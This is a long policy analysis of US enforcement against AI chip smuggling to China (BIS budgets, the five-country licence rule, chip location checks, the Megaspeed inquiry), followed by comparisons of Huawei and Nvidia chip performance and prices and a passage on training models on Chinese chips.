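BIS also had only 25 officers stationed abroad in July 2026, and they deal with all controlled goods, including parts for Russian weapons. The Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America’s Technological Edge* says a single officer was responsible for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 implies about 35,000 smuggled eight-chip servers, or 1,400 for each officer abroad.

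The administration has asked Congress for a large expansion in fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. The figures for the whole bureau come from Mondaq's *BIS seeks significant funding increase for FY 2027*, and the rest from Kessler's testimony.

| | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget of the whole bureau | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement budget | $122 million | $301 million |
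| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Export control officers abroad | 25 | 65 |

Kessler said that his enforcement officials had "more cases and leads than they can handle" and that the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger". He was asking for money at the time, but the size of the trade he has to police supports his claim. The buyer at the centre of the Super Micro case alone spent about 20 times the bureau's annual enforcement budget.

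Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, has said that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). BIS's 2025 penalties did exceed its enforcement budget. But large fines come from established companies that can pay them, while a shell company in Malaysia can close and leave nothing to collect. Agents who had to cover their own salaries through fines might therefore neglect smugglers. More money also won't solve every problem quickly. GAO, the congressional auditor, found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan, although its funding had roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024.

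### Prosecution

Prosecutors can obtain messages and bank records that no seller or inspector sees, and they can threaten people with prison instead of companies with fines. In the Tampa case, the Justice Department says law enforcement also disrupted two shipments before they reached China. One contained ten supercomputers with H100s and the other contained 50 H200s. Disrupting shipments that early is unusual, and a lawyer whom Gerut interviewed said most investigations take years to develop.

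US prosecutors also cannot reach several of the people who matter most. Chinese buyers break no Chinese law, and suspects such as Chang and Shao can avoid trial by staying away from countries that would extradite them. Prosecution therefore mainly deters people who live in the United States or an allied country, or who want to do business there.

More informants would shorten the delay. Grunewald and Fist want Congress to reward whistleblowers, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does in fraud cases. The commission's programme has helped collect between $7 billion and $22 billion in penalties since 2011. Rewards seem well suited to chip smuggling, because a fake data centre needs warehouse workers, freight agents and accountants, and a reward could easily exceed what a smuggler pays any of them.

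US authorities have also hidden trackers in some shipments of AI chips to catch diversions, according to an August 2025 headline linked in The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026). A tracker can provide evidence within days, but only for a shipment someone already had reason to watch.

### The licence for five countries

Since November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. This lets BIS question a buyer before the chips leave, and it should make prosecution easier. Under the old rules, the first leg of a smuggling route was often legal, so prosecutors had to prove that someone intended to send the servers on to China. Now a company that ships servers to Malaysia without a licence breaks the law, wherever the servers go afterwards.

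Companies that are headquartered in the United States or have an American ultimate parent don't need the licence if they meet certain reporting requirements. Amazon, Microsoft and Google can therefore keep equipping their data centres in the region while local competitors wait for approval. A Thai industry source told The Nation Thailand that this could give American cloud companies an advantage, and that Thai operators would have to spend more on checking their customers. The exemption is reasonable if American companies are easier to trust and to punish, but it is weaker against small front companies. The alleged buyer in the Tampa case was a Florida property firm, and a similar American firm with an address in Singapore would only have to meet the reporting requirements to avoid needing a licence.

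The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also says it will monitor which countries tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips, or a lower status in the US export-control system. It could put foreign companies and people on the Entity List or temporarily bar exports to them. Import restrictions would be a heavy penalty for countries that sell a lot of electronics to the United States, and may be too severe for Washington to impose over a few hundred servers.

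The choice of countries is open to dispute. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that BIS published no country-by-country evidence of diversion. It also raises the question of how much of the problem BIS could have solved by better enforcing existing rules. The evidence for Malaysia and Singapore is fairly strong because they appear in case after case, but the public record contains little about Brazil.

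Another objection is that smugglers will move to countries that aren't on the list. Vietnam and India are not on it, although C4ADS found diverted shipments passing through both. Japan and Taiwan are not on it either. Liaw allegedly sought a substitute buyer for Megaspeed in Japan, and prosecutors say 74 servers left Taiwan for China. BIS partly anticipated this by letting the commerce secretary add countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. But BIS would need evidence first, and evidence of diversion has usually taken a year or more to appear, much longer than a broker needs to register a company in Hanoi.

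### What Singapore, Malaysia and Taiwan have done

American investigators depend on local police and customs for most enforcement on these routes. Singapore has brought its own fraud cases, and it joined Commerce investigators in inspecting Megaspeed in June 2025. After the November rule, its government said that it did not "condone companies using their association with Singapore" to break other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Singapore also has a lot to lose from the rule, which could end the region's data-centre boom, Garekar (2026) warns in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*.

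Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export American high-performance AI chips or move them through the country. Traders who want to send servers to China therefore have to hide them from Malaysian customs as well as from BIS. The seizures in 2026 suggest that officers are enforcing this rule, at least when they have reason to inspect a shipment.

Taiwan acted later but more forcefully. *Nvidia Chip Smuggling and the Taiwan-China Semiconductor Crackdown* (Wondrasek, 2026) reports that prosecutors in Keelung, a port near Taipei, detained three people in May 2026 over false export documents for Super Micro servers. In the following weeks investigators searched six homes and the offices of Super Micro, the electronics firm Albatron Technology and the data-centre operator Chief Telecom. They seized about 50 servers before the machines could leave the island.

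If those servers belonged to the order of 130 in the later indictment, Taiwan stopped more than a third of the order, and most of the rest had already gone. That is a much better result than American prosecutors usually get, and Taiwan achieved it by acting close to the port while the scheme was still running. But Wondrasek, who writes for a software company's blog, also reports that in mid-2026 Taiwan had no specific crime of smuggling AI chips to China, so prosecutors had to rely on forgery and false customs declarations, which carry lighter penalties. The government was considering a criminal ban but worried about retaliation from Beijing.

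### Checking a chip's location

A chip could also help to prove where it is. Manufacturers can store a secret key inside each chip, which the chip uses to sign messages. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took. Nobody can prepare the reply in advance because nobody knows the number. And because no signal travels faster than light, about 300,000 kilometres per second, the delay sets a limit on the distance:

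greatest possible distance = 300,000 km/s × reply time ÷ 2

Suppose a company says its chips are in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and the trusted server is in nearby Singapore. If a chip replies in 4 milliseconds, it can be at most 300,000 × 0.004 ÷ 2 = 600 kilometres from the server, so it can't be in Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away. A reply from Shenzhen would take at least 17 milliseconds at the speed of light and about 26 through optical fibre. Relaying messages through a computer in Johor wouldn't help a smuggler, because the messages would still have to travel to Shenzhen and back.

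A slow reply proves much less. A delay of 30 milliseconds could come from a chip up to 4,500 kilometres away, perhaps in Shenzhen, or from one on a busy network in Johor. The method can therefore prove that a chip is outside China but not that it is inside. It also works badly near the Chinese border. Parts of Taiwan are less than 200 kilometres from the mainland, so a reply to a server there would have to arrive within about a millisecond to rule out a chip across the strait.

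Dummy servers would fail this test because a replica has no key to sign with. But an owner who has smuggled the chips can disconnect them from the internet. The check then produces a list of chips that don't respond, some of which will be broken or in storage. Somebody still has to visit the site, although they would know which serial numbers to look for and which company bought the chips. A skilled attacker might also extract the key and use it in a computer outside China. The check also doesn't identify who is using a chip, so it does nothing about remote access.

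Grunewald and Fist proposed that BIS require importers to prove regularly where their chips are. The proof relies on software, so the requirement could also cover chips already in use if their owners install the software. The new licences are an obvious place for BIS to add this condition in the five countries, at least for buyers who are not exempt.

### Nvidia's objections and the Chip Security Act

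Nvidia has argued publicly against building controls into its chips. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that kill switches and backdoors would give hackers a way into important systems and damage trust in American technology. This is a strong argument against a switch that can disable a chip remotely, but a much weaker one against a signed reply, which reveals the chip's location without giving anyone control of it. The commercial concern is more serious, because Chinese officials had already questioned Nvidia about alleged tracking functions in the H20, and other foreign customers may not want hardware that reports to the US government.

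In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had developed its own location software, which customers could choose to install. It would estimate a chip's location from the delay in the chip's messages to Nvidia's servers. The software would help an honest company prove it still has its chips, but a smuggler would not install it.

Nvidia seems to accept that a mandatory chip-tracking system is possible. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the Chip Security Act, says Nvidia representatives told him "yeah, of course we can do this" but put nothing in writing. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Both quotations appear in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises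 an MIT Technology Review report. Nvidia did not comment. The two positions are easier to reconcile if the association is more concerned about the cost and untested deadlines than about whether tracking is physically possible.

The act is now close to becoming law. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. His was the last approval the sponsors needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) published the defence bill's negotiated text on 8 December. *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Congress is on track to pass the bill within days. Both chambers still have to vote and the president has to sign it, but Congress has passed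 a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

Passing the act wouldn't necessarily put location checks in chips. The version that a House committee approved in March, which Rehman quotes, gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported chips. The department can choose among several mechanisms, including periodic audits at the buyer's site. If it chose audits alone, the act would mostly expand the safeguard that allegedly failed in the Super Micro case. Even location checks would come too late for hundreds of thousands of chips that are probably in China already.

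### The dispute over the Megaspeed investigation

Enforcement also depends on whether officials pursue a case that involves a powerful company. Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026) quotes a November 2026 New York Times report that Commerce investigators had spent months examining Megaspeed when their work suddenly stopped. After Nvidia's lawyer called Kessler, investigators had to clear contact with Nvidia through him, according to YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026). Commerce has not said who gave that order.

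Some of the sequence is undisputed. Commerce investigators interviewed Alice Huang in June 2025, a month after their broader request for Nvidia's records. A Commerce official told Reuters that in August Nvidia contacted the investigators directly, asked to meet one of them, and said Kessler had told the company it could talk to them. AsiaOne's *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation* (2026) gives this account. The case later moved to the Justice Department, at that department's request according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

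Members of both parties have asked for explanations. In a letter on 11 November, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators told the White House and the Commerce and State departments to preserve their records and asked why officials who knew about the concerns had not stopped chips from reaching Megaspeed. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, requested briefings from Nvidia and Commerce by 2 December. Two House Democrats, Gregory Meeks and Sydney Kamlager-Dove, asked Lutnick for documents by 1 December and asked whether his department had let Nvidia "interfere with enforcement activity".

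BIS replied that it "conducts all enforcement strictly by the book". Nvidia said that, as an American company, it answers officials' questions and asks them for guidance, and that it looked forward to working with Congress. Megaspeed said it complies with all applicable laws.

None of the undisputed facts proves interference. Lawyers for a company that has been asked for records often talk to investigators, and a criminal case has to reach the Justice Department eventually. An instruction to route contact with one company through the head of the bureau would be harder to explain, especially if investigators then stopped asking about that company's own sales. The December indictment shows that federal prosecutors did pursue Megaspeed's alleged role in diverting Super Micro servers, but leaves unclear whether anyone continued the Commerce investigators' work on the chips Megaspeed bought elsewhere.

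### Whether enforcement lowers the flow or moves it

Smugglers clearly try to adapt when a seller refuses them. Wondrasek also says that traffic shifts to Vietnam when Thailand comes under scrutiny, and to Malaysia when Singapore does, but gives no figures. Investigators have found more routes over time partly because they have looked in more places, so a growing list of countries doesn't show that the trade moved from one to the next.

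The 2026 trade data show little sign that the March arrests stopped the smuggling, and seizures alone are unlikely to stop it. A B300 server that costs $400,000 in the United States sells for about $1.1 million on the Chinese black market, according to Wondrasek. At those prices, a smuggler could lose almost two of every three servers and still break even, not counting bribes and transport.

On the other hand, such prices and the rise in H200 prices during 2026 suggest that smugglers can't cheaply switch countries and bring in as many servers as they like. Nobody has separated the effect of American enforcement on prices from that of Beijing's import restrictions. Still, the most likely reading is that enforcement has made smuggling slower and more expensive and kept out some chips, while much of the trade has continued by other routes.

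The five-country licence will be a better test because it affects several of the main routes at once. If smugglers move elsewhere, shipments of AI servers to countries such as Vietnam and India should jump in early 2027, and China should keep recording far more server imports than its neighbours record as exports. If the licence reduces smuggling, that gap should shrink. Nvidia's pause in shipments to four of the five countries will make the result harder to interpret while it lasts.

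## How Chinese chips compare with Nvidia's in performance and price

The price a Chinese developer will pay for a smuggled Nvidia chip depends partly on which chips it can buy at home. The main domestic option is Huawei's Ascend line, which is well behind Nvidia's newest chips, though the gap varies by measure. Nvidia's B300 is almost seven times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950DT at 4-bit arithmetic, but only twice as fast at reading its memory.

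### The chips side by side

The table gives dense speeds in trillions of operations per second. Most figures are the makers' own, and those for the 960DT are targets. A dash means the chip lacks the format or the figure is uncertain.

| Chip | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | First shipments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | About 790 | – | – | 128 | 3.2 | 2025 |
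| Huawei Ascend 950PR | – | 1,000 | 2,000 | 128 | 1.6 | Early 2026 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | – | 1,000 | 2,000 | 144 | 4 | Late 2026 |
| Huawei Ascend 960DT | – | 2,000 | 4,000 | 288 | 9.6 | Early 2027 (planned) |
| Cambricon 690 | Over 700 | – | – | 196 | – | 2026 (unconfirmed) |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 296 | – | 96 | 4 | 2024 |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 1,979 | – | 80 | 3.35 | 2022 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 1,979 | – | 141 | 4.8 | 2024 |
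| Nvidia B300 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 13,500 | About 270 | 8 | 2025 |
| Nvidia Rubin | – | 17,500 | 35,000 | 288 | 22 | Late 2026 |

In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire puts the 910C's total processing performance (TPP) at 80% of an H200's. DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C performed 60% as well as an H100, which has the same TPP as the H200. Relative to Nvidia's chip, the 910C was therefore about a quarter slower in use than its specifications suggest.

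Huawei lists the 950DT with either 144 or 96 gigabytes of memory at the same bandwidth. Epoch AI expects the first units to have 96, because China's leading memory maker, CXMT, probably can't yet mass-produce the taller memory stacks that the larger version needs. The 960DT's speeds come from a Huawei conference in September, as reported in 李's *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！* (2026), and its memory figures come from ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026).

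Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer, is one of Huawei's main domestic rivals. Figures from a brokerage note, quoted in 观察者网's *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价*, put its 690 chip at about 70% of an H100's 16-bit speed. If they are right, the 690 probably outruns the Ascend 950 in that format. The note says the 690 has been in mass production since early 2026, but Cambricon had not formally launched it by September, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026). Its official flagship was still the 590, which McGuire rates at 80% of an A100, a chip that Nvidia released in 2020.

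### How the gap changes with the measure

Nvidia's B300 is 6.75 times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950 at 4 bits and 4.5 times as fast at 8 bits, which is the fairer comparison for training. If the 950's speed halves again at 16 bits, as is usual, the B300 is about 4.5 times as fast there too.

Inference has two stages that need different things from a chip. During prefill, the model reads the user's whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. During decode, it writes the answer one token at a time and has to read its parameters from memory again for each token, so memory bandwidth limits its speed. A 950DT could deliver half the performance of a B300 in decode, but it delivers between a seventh and a fifth in prefill.

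Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill and gave it slower memory. Epoch thinks this memory isn't HBM. The memory modules in a purported photograph of the chip are too far from the logic dies for HBM's dense wiring, and the memory's bandwidth is closer to that of the cheaper memory used in phones and laptops. Reuters reports that Huawei describes it as its own HBM technology. The 950PR's 4-bit speed and bandwidth roughly match those of Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000, a professional graphics card.

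Huawei's 950DT compares better with older Nvidia chips. It has half the 8-bit speed of an H100 and somewhat more memory bandwidth. It is more than three times as fast as the H20 at 8 bits, with equal bandwidth. A buyer who can get a 950DT therefore now has little reason to choose the H20, which Nvidia weakened for the Chinese market, apart from Nvidia's software. The H200 still has twice the 950DT's arithmetic speed and 20% more bandwidth.

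### Why Nvidia's chips are faster

The B300 is faster partly because it contains more silicon. Its two logic dies are each close to the 850-square-millimetre limit, while the Ascend 950's two dies measure about 400 square millimetres each, so the B300 has about twice the area. Denser transistors, clock speed, power and the design of the arithmetic units account for another factor of roughly two, which brings the gap in 8-bit performance to about 4.5 times.

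Huawei's earlier 910C has two larger dies, each about 665 square millimetres, and its TPP is more than 50% higher than the 950's. In December 2025 McGuire said this drop in TPP might be a sign that Huawei was struggling to produce advanced chips in China, since TSMC had illicitly made many of the dies for the 910 series. Epoch thinks Huawei chose smaller dies to get more usable ones from SMIC, the leading Chinese chip manufacturer.

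A simple model of defects shows why that could be worthwhile. If defects fall at random across a wafer (the disc of silicon from which a factory cuts its dies), the share of dies without any is:

share of good dies = e^(−defects per mm² × die area in mm²)

Epoch gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre phone chip with a 70% yield, which implies 0.0026 defects per square millimetre. At that rate, 18% of 665-square-millimetre dies would be flawless, compared with 35% of 400-square-millimetre dies. A wafer also fits about 1.7 times as many of the smaller dies, so it would supply 3.3 times as many good ones. Although each finished 950 has about 63% of a 910C's TPP, a wafer of the smaller dies would still provide about twice as much computing power.

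The real advantage is probably smaller, because designers can switch off a faulty part of a die and sell the rest. But the calculation weakens the case that the 950 is a step backwards. Both chips have a TPP of about 10 per square millimetre of logic, so Huawei seems to have reduced the chip's size without reducing its efficiency.

Transistor density is harder for Huawei to change. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for the TSMC process Nvidia uses for Rubin. US and allied export controls keep SMIC from buying the most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print a chip's finest patterns. SMIC has to print those patterns in several passes on older machines, which is slower and leaves more room for error.

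Epoch doesn't expect Chinese replacements for these machines until after 2030. SMIC's next process should raise density by about 20%, to 137 million transistors per square millimetre. TSMC will have moved to a denser process by then, so the twofold gap will probably last through the decade.

A company that can't shrink its transistors can put more silicon in each package. Nvidia is doing this too, with a more mature supplier, TSMC, which plans to enlarge its packages from 5.5 times the area of the largest possible die in 2026 to 14 times in 2028. Huawei's partners will have to assemble larger packages from dies with lower yields, and one bad connection can waste several good dies and their scarce memory.

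### Huawei's roadmap after September 2026

Huawei published a three-year chip roadmap in September 2025. On 17 September 2026 its rotating chairman, Wang Tao, announced that the 960DT would arrive three quarters ahead of that schedule and the 960PR one quarter ahead (董 2026, *华为全联接大会*). Huawei plans to release a new generation every year after that.

| Chip | Date in the 2025 plan | Date in the 2026 plan | 4-bit speed (trillion operations per second) |
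|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 960DT | Late 2027 | First quarter of 2027 | 4,000 |
| Ascend 960PR | Late 2027 | Third quarter of 2027 | About 8,000 |
| Ascend 970 | Late 2028 | 2028 | About 14,000 |
| Ascend 980 | – | 2029 | About twice the 970's |

Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* that the 960PR would be twice as fast as people expected. The earlier plan implied a speed of 4,000, which suggests 8,000 for the 960PR. Somala and Bye (2026) say in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei aims for a sevenfold improvement over two generations, which would take the speed from 2,000 for the 950 to 14,000 for the 970.

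Hardly any of the sevenfold improvement can come from better transistors. Epoch expects SMIC to make the 960 on the same process as the 950, and the 970 on the next process, which is 20% denser. The 960DT is twice as fast as the 950 at 8 bits, so it probably has about twice as much logic silicon. The 960PR's extra 4-bit speed is easier to obtain. Somala and Bye explain that the updated chips' new architecture does more calculations with the same silicon by favouring low-precision formats. The improvement will therefore probably be smaller in the formats that developers use for training.

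The dates and the speeds are both uncertain. According to 李, Wang said that the 960DT would be "ready" in the first quarter of 2027, which could mean anything from finished samples to large deliveries. The 950PR arrived on time in early 2026, but the first card to carry it is 22% slower than the design figure. The 960DT also needs memory more than twice as fast as the 950DT's, and Epoch puts Chinese HBM two generations behind the best.

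### LogicFolding

Huawei's longer-term plan is to use a method called LogicFolding, which splits a circuit between two layers of logic and bonds one on top of the other. This can fit twice as many transistors above each square millimetre of the package without shrinking them. In May 2026 He Tingbo, who runs Huawei's semiconductor division, said the company expected to use it to match 1.4-nanometre chips by 2031, as reported in Caixin's *Huawei Targets 1.4-Nanometer Chip Performance by 2031 With New Design Architecture* (2026).

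Stacking also shortens some wires, because a signal that would have crossed a large die can take a short vertical path to the other layer. A chip can run only as fast as its slowest path allows, so this can raise its clock speed. Huawei hopes eventually to stack memory on logic as well. In an ordinary AI chip, data enters through the edges of the logic die. If the die's length and width double, its area quadruples but its edges only double in length, so the number of arithmetic units grows faster than the number of connections supplying them with data. Memory directly above the die could connect across its whole surface.

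The first chip Huawei is folding, a phone chip, offers some evidence. Huawei reports a 54% increase in density, to 238 million transistors per square millimetre, along with 41% less power and a 13% higher clock speed. Epoch notes that the chip can't deliver the power saving and the higher clock speed at the same time. Huawei measured the power saving with the new chip running at 2.5 gigahertz and 0.9 volts, and its predecessor at 2.75 gigahertz and 1.1 volts.

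A chip's switching power is roughly proportional to its clock speed times the square of its voltage. The lower clock speed and voltage alone would therefore cut power by 1 − (2.5 ÷ 2.75) × (0.9 ÷ 1.1)² = 39%, almost the whole saving. Huawei says that at these lower settings the folded chip performs as well as the old one, and folding may allow this. But the result is a much narrower achievement than a new generation of transistors, which would normally improve speed, power and cost together.

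The density figure should also be read with care, because Huawei divides the number of transistors in both layers by the area of one layer. A folded chip still uses two layers' worth of silicon. LogicFolding could therefore make Huawei's chips faster without increasing the computing power it gets from each SMIC wafer.

AI chips will be much harder to fold into two stacked layers than phone chips. At the defect rate in Epoch's example, about half the two-layer stacks of the small phone die would work, while only 1% or 2% of stacks made from 800-square-millimetre dies would. Huawei could avoid part of this loss by testing dies before bonding them, but it would still discard most of the large ones. An AI chip also produces hundreds of watts of heat, compared with perhaps 10 for a phone chip, and the heat from one layer has to escape past the other.

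China has some advantages in chip packaging. Its companies have decades of experience, and US controls don't cover most of the machines that align and bond dies. At Besi, a leading maker of such machines, China's share of sales rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter.

Even if the technology works, Huawei does not plan to fold an Ascend chip's logic into stacked layers until 2030. Nvidia reportedly intends to stack logic in its Feynman generation in 2028, using 1.6-nanometre-class transistors. Two such layers would have more than 500 million transistors per square millimetre, nearly four times as many as the single layer in Huawei's 2028 chip.

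### How far behind Huawei will be

In December 2025 McGuire estimated that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and would be seventeen times as powerful by the second half of 2027. Epoch forecast almost the same gap, 17.5-fold by 2027, but put the current gap at nearly sevenfold. The estimates of the current gap differ mainly because McGuire compared Nvidia's chips with Huawei's 910C, which has a higher total processing performance (TPP) than the 950.

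Epoch's figure of 17.5 is the ratio of Rubin's 4-bit speed to the Ascend 950's. That comparison made sense when Huawei's next chip was due at the very end of 2027, but the new schedule has chips arriving earlier. Rubin would be 8.75 times as fast as the 960DT, due early in 2027, and a little over four times as fast as the 960PR, due in the third quarter. On paper, the gap is widening sharply now as Rubin reaches customers, but it may narrow in 2027.

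The ratio between Chinese and Nvidia chips' performance changes with each launch, so the number of years Chinese chips are behind may be a more useful measure. That lag also depends on the specification. The 960DT would match the H100's 8-bit speed more than four years after that chip began shipping. A 970 with a 4-bit speed of 14,000 would roughly equal the B300 after three years. In memory bandwidth, the 960DT would overtake Nvidia's Blackwell generation only a little over two years after the first Blackwell chips arrived in late 2024.

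Epoch says in its full study that Huawei's chips will stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. Somala and Bye, writing after Huawei's announcement, put the lag at around four years. Their estimate seems about right for training, where 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic matter most, and a little pessimistic for inference.

Huawei thinks such comparisons measure the wrong thing. The Straits Times (2026), in *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*, quotes Guo Ping, who chairs Huawei's supervisory board, telling new employees in September, "We are closing the gap by innovating chip architectures." He cited Apple as a company that began behind in processors and caught up through redesign and software. In the same article, Morgan Stanley analyst Charlie Chan says the "effective gap" is narrowing because of better packaging, optical networks and closer coordination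 of hardware and software.

This argument has some merit because customers buy whole systems. Four and a half 950DTs match one B300's 8-bit speed and together have more than twice its memory and bandwidth. If Huawei can connect them well, a customer serving a large model might prefer them to the B300. Huawei also says its latest networking raises utilization in a 100,000-chip cluster from 20% to 35%, which would let each chip do 75% more work.

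Better packaging, networking and software narrow the gap only if Huawei gains more from them than Nvidia, which is improving all three at the same time. Buyers also still have to pay for four and a half chips.

### What a dollar buys

No reliable price for the 950DT existed when Epoch compared the chips' value for money, so it assumed $20,000. It put the B300 at about $40,000. At those prices, the B300 provides 0.34 trillion 4-bit operations per second per dollar, 3.4 times the 950DT's 0.10 trillion. Both provide 0.2 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth per dollar, so a customer with enough space and electricity could have considered them equally good value for decode.

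Prices reported since then make the comparison much less favorable to Huawei. In September 2026 Reuters reported, citing two people, that Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255) for a 950DT card. The price had risen by 20% to 50% in two months, depending on the contract, so the earlier quotes were already about $25,000 to $31,000. The Straits Times puts the increase at 60%. At the new price, the 950DT, Huawei's training chip, costs almost as much as a B300 does outside China.

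The table shows what $1,000 buys at several prices. Each of the two black-market prices is one-eighth of the reported price of a complete server, which is about $1.1 million for the B300 and $900,000 for the H200.

| Chip and price | 4-bit speed per $1,000 (trillion operations per second) | 8-bit speed per $1,000 (trillion operations per second) | Bandwidth per $1,000 (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300 at $40,000 | 338 | 113 | 200 |
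| B300 at 1.5 times that price | 225 | 75 | 133 |
| B300 at twice that price | 169 | 56 | 100 |
| B300 on the black market, $137,500 | 98 | 33 | 58 |
| 950DT at Epoch's $20,000 | 100 | 50 | 200 |
| 950DT at $37,255 | 54 | 27 | 107 |
| 950PR at $11,900 | 168 | 84 | 134 |
| H200 on the black market, $112,500 | – | 18 | 43 |

A smuggler can therefore charge twice the normal price for a B300 and still offer about three times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar as a 950DT, and twice as much 8-bit arithmetic. Bandwidth per dollar would be about the same for both chips. They would offer equal 8-bit arithmetic per dollar only if the B300 cost about $168,000, more than four times its normal price.

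Black-market prices have come quite close to that level. At $1.1 million per server, the B300's advantage at 8 bits shrinks to about 20%, though the comparison slightly favors the Ascend because its price excludes the rest of the server. The B300 quote is also several months old, and H200 prices have risen steeply since. At the latest reported price, a smuggled H200 provides less 8-bit arithmetic and less bandwidth per dollar than a 950DT.

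If buyers really are paying $900,000 for an H200 server, they must want something these specifications leave out. Nvidia's software is the obvious candidate. Another is availability, since the 950DT was due on sale only in the last quarter of 2026. But the $900,000 figure comes from one person and may not be typical.

Huawei's other chips are much cheaper. The 950PR sold for more than 80,000 yuan in September, about $11,900, up from 60,000 at the start of the year. At that price and its design speed, it offers three times as much arithmetic per dollar as the 950DT. The older 910C cost more than 110,000 yuan, or $16,400. That works out to about 48 trillion 16-bit operations per second per $1,000, compared with 56 trillion for a B300 at the ordinary price. A Chinese company that could get only Ascend chips might reasonably prefer the 910C to its successor for some training work.

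The 950PR and 950DT contain the same logic die, so the $25,000 price difference between them must come mostly from the memory and its scarcity. Reuters reports that Chinese chipmakers increasingly buy HBM on the grey market, typically at several times what buyers elsewhere pay. US controls on memory therefore raise the price of Chinese chips as well as limiting how many Huawei can make.

Nvidia has told customers that its prices will rise too, by over 15% for systems shipped from early 2027, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (2026). Even at $46,000, a B300 would provide more than 3.5 times as much 8-bit speed per dollar as a 950DT at its September price.

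The Ascend prices are quotes that people described to reporters, and a very large customer may pay less. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times. At the quoted price, the cards alone would cost about $6 billion. About 36,000 B300s would together have the same 8-bit speed and cost $1.4 billion at the ordinary price, or $2.8 billion at twice that price.

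Electricity changes the comparison only slightly. Including its share of the server's power use, a B300 draws about 1.75 kilowatts. Over four years of constant use at an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs about $4,900. If a 950DT draws 1 kilowatt on the same basis, somewhat less than an H200, the 4.5 chips needed to match the B300's 8-bit speed would use about $12,600 of electricity, on top of a purchase price of $168,000.

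Power consumption matters more where a data centre can't get a larger grid connection. Nvidia's advantage in such places is growing, since the company says Rubin delivers 5.4 times Blackwell's performance per megawatt. But China has less trouble supplying electricity than chips. McGuire, who argues for keeping the controls, counts power generation among the areas where China equals or surpasses the United States.

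## Whether frontier models can be trained on Chinese chips

A developer trains a model on thousands of chips at once, so weak chips can still be useful if enough of them work well together. At least one company has already trained a very large model from scratch on Chinese chips. In June 2026 Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery company, released LongCat-2.0, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model that it had pretrained on about 50,000 Chinese chips in a little over a month. It is harder to establish how many more chips, and how much more time and engineering, such a run takes than one on Nvidia's hardware.

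### What decides how long a run takes

The length of a training run follows from a simple formula:

training time = operations needed ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × utilization × share of time the cluster is running)

To measure utilization, engineers multiply the tokens a cluster processes per second by the operations each token needs, then divide by the cluster's peak speed. The rule of thumb in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) is to aim for more than 40% in training and to look for a fault if utilization is below 30%.

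Nvidia's customers often miss that target too. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports a pretraining run on B300s that reached 21% of the chips' 16-bit peak while running steadily. Warming up again after each restart lowered the average to 18%. A comparison that assumes 40% for Nvidia but uses a measured figure for Huawei may therefore be unfair to Huawei.

The chips training a model have to combine their results at every step, so they all wait for the slowest one. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes pretraining on a cluster of 504 Nvidia B200s, where a single slow server could stall the whole job. The team kept three of its 63 servers as spares.

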